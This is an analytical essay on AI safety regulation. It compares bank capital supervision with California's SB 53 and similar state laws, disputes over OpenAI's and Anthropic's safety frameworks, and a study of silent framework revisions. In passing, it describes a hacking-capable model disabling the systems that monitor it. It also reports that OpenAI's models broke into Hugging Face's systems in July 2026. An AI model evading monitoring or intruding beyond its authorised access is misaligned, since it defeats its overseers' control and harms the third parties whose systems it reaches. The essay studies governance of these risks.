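In *Paradoxes and Failures* (2012), the British legal scholar Julia Black looked for the wider causes of the financial crisis. Among other regulatory methods, she examined reliance on firms' own management and controls, which regulators in several countries had favoured before the crisis. She argues that a bank designs its controls to meet its own objectives, which differ from the public's. Its managers want to avoid losses that would hurt the bank, but have little reason to count what its failure would cost everyone else. An inspector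 may therefore find that the controls work as designed even though the public is badly exposed.

The method also requires supervisors who can win arguments with a bank's managers. During the boom, the banks were profitable, politicians wanted light regulation, and officials who doubted a model had to persuade people who were better paid and knew the model better. Many of the banks' own directors did not understand the risks either, which undermines the assumption that the company knows best and that officials can rely on its knowledge.

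Black's account fits Bear Stearns only in part. The firm had an internal limit on mortgage securities, and the limit revealed the danger. But managers let traders exceed it, and officials who knew this did not respond adequately. Better controls would not have helped unless somebody had been willing to enforce them.

### A floor under the models

After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept internal models but limited how much they could lower a bank's capital requirement. Under rules it completed in 2017, a bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard weights. It must use the modelled figure or 72.5% of the standard one, whichever is higher.

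For an unrated company, the standard weight is normally 100%. If all of a bank's loans were like the €10 million one above, estimated default probabilities of 1% would give a modelled weight of 92.3%, and the floor would have no effect. Estimates of 0.5% would give 69.6%, which the floor would raise to 72.5%. Cutting the estimates to 0.1% would lower the modelled weight to about 30%, but the bank would gain nothing because the floor would keep the weight at 72.5%. Officials can apply the floor without proving that the estimates are wrong or even understanding the models.

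Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. The European Union began at 50% in 2025, moved to 55% in 2026, and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain postponed its start to January 2027. Canada began early and reached 67.5%, but in 2025 it postponed the last step indefinitely. American regulators never finalized the version they proposed in 2023, though a 2010 law already holds the largest American banks to the full standard requirement. Governments that worry about their banks' competitiveness have a reason to wait for one another.

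The main objection to a floor is that it brings back the fault Basel II was meant to correct. Suppose the floor already determines a bank's total required capital, and the bank can lend to either of two unrated companies, whose chances of default it honestly estimates at 0.1% and 1%. Either loan would add the same amount to the required capital, so the bank has a reason to choose the riskier company, which pays more interest. For a bank that specialises in very safe loans, the floor can more than double the capital it needs, although it has done nothing wrong.

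How much this matters depends on how many of the low estimates are correct. If a bank reports 0.1% for loans whose true figure is 1%, a floor recovers about two-thirds of the missing capital. If 0.1% is correct, the floor imposes the cost of extra capital for much less benefit. Officials would not need the floor if they could reliably tell the two banks apart. Behn and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that a coarse rule can beat a refined one when officials cannot enforce the refined one. The results Behn and colleagues report support that view for bank lending, though they did not weigh the missing capital against the benefits of extra credit.

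### Without a record of defaults

Bank supervisors failed to notice the bias even though they had far better data than any AI regulator will have. Suppose a bank has a thousand borrowers and estimates that each has a 0.5% chance of defaulting in a year, when the true chance is 1%. The bank would expect five defaults that year but see about ten. If defaults were independent, ten or more would occur only about 3% of the time under the bank's estimate, so a supervisor would have grounds for suspicion within a year. In practice, detecting the error takes longer because recessions make borrowers default together.

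Suppose Larch estimates that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and the true chance is one in a hundred. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if Larch were right and 90% if it were wrong. An official who saw ten such years would learn almost nothing about whether the estimate was right, and Larch would have replaced the model many times by then.

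The methods of the bank studies are easier to apply to AI developers than the data. Officials could have several developers and an outside laboratory run the same biology test on the same models, without telling them who made each model. If Larch's graders were stricter with other companies' models when they knew who made them, that would be a sign of bias. With only a few developers, the comparison would need many separate tasks to show a reliable difference.

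Larch could also make forecasts that can soon be checked against events, as a trading desk does. Before each outside attack on its biology filter, it could state how many hours it was 90% sure the filter would survive. Over twenty attacks, the filter should fail before the stated time about twice. Six early failures would mean that Larch was overconfident. A good record would show only that Larch understood its filter, but an official cannot learn even that from reading Larch's framework.

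Supervisors should probably also see what a company says about its model when safety rules are not at stake. German bankers set interest rates according to their real opinion of borrowers, but officials never saw those rates. If Larch's sales staff promise drug companies that the model can replace a skilled biologist, while Larch writes in its safety report that the model is little help to novices, an inspector should ask how both can be true. Supervisors should be most suspicious of a company's estimates when bad news would hurt it most. For a bank, that is when its capital runs low, and for Larch it may be when a competitor has just released a better model.

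Capital also differs from an AI safety test in that it can absorb losses of any kind, including those nobody foresaw, and even a bank that has underestimated its risks has some. If Larch's biology test is wrong, the only protection left is whatever limits the damage regardless of the test, such as tight security for the model's weights.

### Bank-style buffers for AI

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes adapting the Basel system to the models that developers use internally. A government body would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures, and look for problems that appear at several developers at once. It would also require stronger safeguards for models with worse scores on three measures, one of which rates how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

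Another, called effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much harm a misbehaving model could do:

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. *A* rates the model's autonomy from 0 to 1, and *R* (unrelated to the *R* in the bank formula) rates how many systems and users it can reach, on the same scale. The higher the score, the more testing, outside auditing and network isolation the developer would have to provide.

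This formula would be easier to game than the banks'. Lowering a default estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts a bank's required capital by a quarter. If Larch rated both autonomy and reach at 0.4 when a fair assessor would say 0.8, its score would fall by three-quarters. Mehta expects gaming and borrows Basel's remedies. Officials would publish standard tables for assigning the ratings, companies would disclose both their own score and the standard one, and auditors could check the inputs. Nobody has yet written or tested the tables, so it is hard to know whether two assessors would agree.

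The ratings are also relative, with 1 standing for the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy, no rating would change, and only the growth in computing power would raise the scores. An absolute scale would more clearly show danger building up across the industry, which the proposal is meant to detect, though Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage.

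The remaining measure adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. In the paper's illustrative figures, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with an ordinary customer's access counts as 0.2. An outside team that spent 200 hours with ordinary access would earn 40 points at most. Larch's own staff, with full access, could earn 100 in the same time, even if officials halved their score for lack of independence. Larch therefore has a reason to give outsiders better access, but only if its own staff can't reach the target.

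Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market that constantly reprices a developer's risk, and no central bank that can step in after a disaster. Mehta also acknowledges that ratios and tiers could look rigorous without being so, and falsely reassure people. Mehta therefore proposes testing the scores in a pilot before anyone relies on them.

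Mehta's pilot would be voluntary at first and become law later. The investment banks joined the SEC's programme because membership lowered their capital requirements and protected their European business, and they could leave at any time. The pilot offers developers no comparable reward, so they would have little to lose by leaving after a bad score.

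## California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework

Unlike the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act took effect on January 1, 2026. California can fine a developer that breaks its framework, a power Massachusetts lacks over factories that ignore their plans.

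### What the state fixes and what the company decides

The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and needs a framework.

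The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

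The company must describe its approach to ten topics. It must explain which capability thresholds it uses, what protections it applies when a model may be dangerous, how it reviews both before release or extensive internal use, and how it handles the risks of internal use. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, makes sure staff carry out the rules, and updates those rules. Finally, it must explain how it takes account of official standards and industry best practice.

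The Act sets no minimum for any of these. Larch could set its biology threshold at a doubling of novices' success or at a tenfold increase. It could promise outside testing before every release, or say that it uses outside testers when it sees fit. Either version would address the required topic, and the Act would then oblige Larch to follow what it wrote.

Larch may also change its framework. It must review the framework every year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making any material change. The Act imposes no waiting period before a change takes effect. Larch could apparently drop the outside attack on its filter from the framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change and its justification four weeks later, though a court might decide that the previously published version still bound it.

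The law gives developers less discretion over some duties. When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but good faith doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

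The Act also covers models the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Act gives officials no power to test the models or to ask for the underlying results.

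### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, although the Attorney General might count several violations in one episode. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

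Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its own procedure, so the Act also protects "covered employees" who report problems. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

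Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify for protection. An engineer on Larch's chatbot team who learns that a colleague faked the biology test is probably not covered. "Illusion" is still too strong, because the Act preserves an older labour law that protects any employee who reports a legal violation, so the engineer could safely report that Larch had broken its framework. The gap is in protection for reporting dangers that the framework permits. It widens as the framework gets vaguer, because a vaguer framework contains fewer commitments that the company could break.

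### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut a model down. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, it would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers.

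Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

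Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June and based its principles on "trust but verify". Companies would manage risks in their own way and disclose what they did, and others would check. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these ideas.

The July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final Act only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to technology industry lobbying and says safety and liability provisions were traded away.

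There is a fairly good case that the companies captured part of the Act's text. According to its opening findings, the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily, so legislators based the central duty on the industry's own practice. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises it for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures.

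But there was a separate reason to let companies decide what their frameworks contain. In 2025, nobody could say with much confidence which tests and safeguards a statute should prescribe. That reason doesn't apply to the audits, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without knowing which promises would be best. Legislators had also allowed more than four years to train auditors. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

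### New York and Illinois

Two other states have followed California. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language modelled on SB 53, and the ban was dropped. Illinois enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

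| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Enacted |
| Safety frameworks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Covered |

New York raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A dedicated office could build expertise that California's emergency planners, who have many other duties, may not. But the German banks also had dedicated supervisors, who still missed the bias in the banks' models.

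### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required.

These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that is good at hacking might disable the systems that monitor it while staff use it inside the company. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

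The disagreement is about a few lines in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model.

| Passage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High cyber capability | Protections against misalignment must reach the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, description of the associated risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass technical safeguards could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks |
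| System card, ten months later | Safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

The requirement does not mention autonomy. OpenAI took the condition from the neighbouring column, which explains why the capability is dangerous, and applied it to the column of safeguards. The company called its wording ambiguous and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

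Another part of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. A separate table lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response whenever a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area, including biology. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. OpenAI could answer that the requirement makes a potential response mandatory. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the Midas Project's is more natural. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also saw no ambiguity. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode as one of the bill's three sponsors, so Calvin knows the law well but is hardly neutral.

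Even on OpenAI's reading, the model must actually lack long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that proxy tests and its internal experts' judgement had shown no such capability, but it admitted in its system card that it had no robust test for autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model did and applied the safeguards against misuse by customers. It also had no definitive evidence about autonomy, but in that case it assumed that the model was below the threshold. Assuming otherwise would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not yet have. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report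 on internal deployment.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February, and by early December it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. It did take action against OpenAI over the July intrusion at Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and it sued in November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Under those older laws a court can order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty.

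The office's silence about GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't show that OpenAI complied. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading or decided that a case about ambiguous wording was too hard to win, or it may still be investigating. It is also legally unclear whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 in February. If it wasn't, departing from it would not by itself have broken the duty to comply, though the ban on misleading statements would still have applied.

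### Why vague promises are safer

Suppose Larch is deciding whether to promise in its framework that an outside team will spend 200 hours attacking the biology filter before each release, or to promise only "appropriate adversarial testing". Larch thinks there is a 20% chance that it will want to cut the testing short next year because a rival has released a better model. If it cuts the testing short, the Attorney General would have perhaps a 50% chance of proving a breach of the precise promise, but only a 2% chance with the vague one.

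At the maximum penalty of $1 million, the precise promise has an expected cost of $100,000 and the vague one $4,000. A company of Larch's size would barely notice a $1 million fine, let alone the $96,000 difference, so the penalty does little to make it keep the precise promise. If legislators raised the maximum to $100 million, Larch would take a fine seriously, and vague wording would save it an expected $9.6 million. Heavier penalties therefore make vague wording more attractive unless the law also controls what the framework must contain.

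A company with a vague framework can keep looking for problems without having to act on what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer feared that a company would stop looking.

Contract law has a partial remedy for ambiguity. California courts can interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, which makes loose drafting risky. SB 53 requires courts to construe the Act itself liberally, but it has no rule for interpreting unclear terms in a company's framework against the company. Such a rule would have removed most of the benefit of OpenAI's ambiguity. It would do less about a promise of "appropriate" testing, which is clear enough but requires almost nothing. To address that, the state would have to set minimum contents for frameworks.

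OpenAI's later conduct fits the theory. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and declared it to be its framework under SB 53. The company kept using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document sorts cyber capability into three tiers but does not attach specific safeguards to each. Instead, the company promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and writes that it "may solicit" outside expertise. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document.

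This looks like the beginning of decoupling, because the more specific commitments are now in the document that OpenAI does not present as its legal framework. But a company might reasonably want one document for its regulators and another for its engineers, since California and the European Union define the relevant risks differently from the Preparedness Framework, which counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law also did not create the vagueness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already faulted the standard for misalignment safeguards, to "sufficiently minimize the risk", for giving almost no indication of how much protection was enough.

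In September 2026, the Midas Project further alleged that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the models it had released since May, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The tiers it said were missing included those for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying with the law, and it had published assessments of the same models under the Preparedness Framework.

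The claim that OpenAI broke its framework is weaker than it sounds, because the company had promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The Midas Project has a stronger argument under the Act, which requires OpenAI to publish, with every new model, a summary of the risk assessments made under its framework and their results. OpenAI cannot weaken that duty by rewriting its framework. It therefore had to publish a summary of any assessment it made of loss of control. If it made none, it would have to explain why a risk named in its framework did not need one.

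### The case for "trust but verify"

The best defence of the law is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that if legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies check the claims.

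On this view, SB 53 is meant to help legislators write the next law, so critics who complain that it doesn't force companies to be safe are asking too much of it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step that should not be the last. They want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also argue that early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be, will shape the results for years. That leaves a chance to deal with vague frameworks before they become normal.

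The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports the case for the Act. Within days, a small nonprofit compared two public documents and identified a specific discrepancy, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public. The dispute also showed legislators that a duty to comply needs rules for interpreting ambiguous frameworks. However, OpenAI published both kinds of document before the law required them, so the disclosure can't be credited to the Act. The Act's contribution was to make a developer's failure to follow its own published framework a possible offence.

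Enforcement could also discourage developers from disclosing weaknesses. The most damaging facts in the dispute came from OpenAI's own system card, where the company admitted that it lacked a good test for autonomy and adequate monitoring. If the Attorney General had used those admissions to win a penalty, lawyers at every developer would have had a reason to remove similar ones from the next report. There is no sign yet that developers are doing this, but it would seriously undermine a law whose purpose is to collect evidence.

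Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. The law mostly empowers government bodies to receive documents, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as empowering them to verify industry claims. The Attorney General can investigate with a subpoena, as the Hugging Face case showed. That is useful after something has gone wrong, but nobody in state government has a duty to rerun a developer's test before release. A company could therefore publish an honest account of a flawed test and still meet every requirement.

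The Carnegie report had 13 writers and five advisers. It discloses that one writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, another, Michael Chen, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar had also co-led the group behind the 2025 California report, so he helped set the state's approach and now works for a company subject to it.

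These moves show that few people understand the subject and that they pass easily between the institutions that study, make and obey the rules, but they aren't evidence that anyone wrote to please a future employer. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, and the report calls for stronger checks on developers. Better grounds for suspecting capture would be a recommendation that favoured the companies without a safety reason, or a sign that contributors with such ties had argued for weaker checks than the others. Chen's move may even help with verification, because the office that receives the companies' confidential summaries now employs someone who has studied what those summaries should contain.

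## How developers have rewritten their safety frameworks

California lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The justification doesn't have to list the changes, so a reader who wants to know whether Larch has dropped a promise may have to compare the two versions line by line. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared versions of real frameworks this way and measured how much a reader would miss by relying on each company's own account of its changes.

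### Counting silent changes

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies describing their revisions. Zhu recorded 710 commitments from twelve revisions by seven companies, counting any statement that the company would follow a practice, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. If a change strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another, Zhu counts the commitment as weaker.

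For each material change, Zhu asked what somebody who had read only the company's account would know. Zhu calls the change announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its topic but not the direction or substance, and silent if the account doesn't identify it at all. That gives two rates:

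strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose Larch publishes a new version with a short changelog.

| Change to Larch's framework | Changelog entry | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The biology test grows from 60 volunteers to 120 | "Doubled the size of the biology test" | Announced |
| The threshold rises from twice the normal success rate to three times | "Raised the biology threshold" | Announced |
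| Larch will publish a yearly security report, a new commitment | "Added a yearly security report" | Announced |
| The outside team gets 100 hours instead of 200 | "Updated outside testing" | Partially announced |
| If the team defeats the filter, Larch "may" delay release, where it used to promise that it "will" | None | Silent |

The strict rate is two in five, and the lenient rate is one in five. Three of the four changes to existing commitments weaken them.

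The rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If Larch had made three separate promises about outside testing and weakened them all, the same vague entry would cover three changes, and the strict rate would be four in seven, or 57%.

### What Zhu found

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and published no account of them. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which companies made 64% silently on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The two rates differ because, for about a third of the changes, the company named the topic without saying what had changed. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers the rates to 49% and 20%.

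Longer accounts did not clearly help. Anthropic's account of its largest revision ran to more than 14,000 words, with a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of a smaller revision ran to 358 words, with a strict rate of 48%. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, leaves nothing out, but readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the largest.

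Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, about 250 changes added or strengthened commitments and about 230 weakened, removed or moved them. But these counts weight a promise to pause training the same as a promise to hold a meeting, so a company could look stricter by adding many small promises while dropping a large one.

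On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings had the higher rate in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the topic of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling but doesn't infer intent, because the staff who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

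Zhu was the only human who judged the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the rules, settled the disputed cases. Other Claude models then checked a sample. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the companies had announced. Agreement on the latter was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

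The lenient rate is especially uncertain. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. Models from one family may also share misreadings. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, though its results were close to the average. Nobody has made a similar count for companies in other regulated industries, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

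### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

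Zhu found 86 material changes in this revision, including these:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Did Anthropic's account identify the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in certain competitive situations | Yes |
| Last resort for security | "we will delete model weights" | Removed | Yes, as part of a wider class |
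| Unclear dangers | Anthropic will "maintain a list of capabilities" that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | No |
| Security audits | Plans for audits, with independent testing by expert attackers | Moved to a separate compliance document, in more general terms | No |

Anthropic still promises to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the set of safeguards it already uses against chemical and biological weapons.

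Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case for its own. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless about safety.

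The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic widened the exception in 2024. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax, and it now starts from looser ones that it may tighten.

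In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were released before the results came in. The company also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that a single developer could not achieve some of the higher safeguards. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic conceded in the policy itself that this situation had not yet arisen.

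According to Williams and Freund, another of the company's reasons was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is the incentive not to look for problems that Coglianese and Lazer worried about.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also promised a list of safety goals and will grade itself against them. It will publish any new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, a stricter deadline than California's. But the goals are not binding, and the policy guarantees an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information.

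Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's revision of its policy but came to support it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. That is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause. But a promise can also change what a company does long before it is tested. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons questions, because it needed them to comply. Public goals may create some of the same pressure, but the company faces only embarrassment if it misses one.

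### A second document for the law

Two months before this revision, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under California's Act. Anthropic presented the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considered best practice, which could go beyond the law or differ from it. It also praised the Act for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments.

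As with OpenAI's two documents, the split is sensible because the law and the company define the risks differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy is about threats to humanity's existence or the stability of the world, a much higher bar than California's. The compliance document also covers cyberattacks, which version 3.0 does not treat as a separate category. A single document would force Anthropic either to stretch its own policy to fit each new statute or to make every ambition in it enforceable. The second option would give its lawyers a reason to cut the ambitions.

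Zhu reproduces a changelog showing that in June and July 2026 Anthropic revised its compliance document to match changes in its voluntary policy, including a new definition of the point at which AI automates research. This suggests that the compliance document is not only for display. If it were, staff would make decisions under the voluntary policy and the compliance document would drift away from it. But in these cases the voluntary policy determined the contents of the compliance document, so the law held Anthropic to a threshold that the company had just redefined.

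Outsiders can't check much more than that, because Anthropic removed the three earlier versions of the compliance document from its website and readers can see only the company's summary of the changes. In the summary for March 2026, Anthropic mentions new, early-stage tiers for harmful manipulation and otherwise says only that it revised the risk tiers in all four categories to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". The separation looks more like sensible drafting than decoupling, but settling the question would require evidence that the compliance document had changed a decision.

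### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that posed more than a medium risk after safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Version 2, which replaced it and later became the subject of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

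OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its safety requirements in response to changes in what other developers are doing. The company would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The idea is presumably that holding back a model achieves little once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That can be true for one company and one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. If a competitor tests its filter for only 50 hours, Larch can cut its own testing from 200 hours to 100 and still meet the condition of being the more careful of the two. If the competitor then drops to 20 hours, Larch can drop to 50.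 Each cut may add little risk by itself.

OpenAI announced this exception, but it did not announce or explain another change. In the first version, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. According to Zhu, all that remains is a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions the difference.

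### How much the frameworks promised to begin with

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody has identified yet. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" to describe what they would do in an emergency.

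Stelling and colleagues tested whether scores were low because the criteria are too demanding for a young field. They combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of its competitors' best practices would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, such as rules on who can veto a release. Companies can copy these practices from older industries without waiting for better science.

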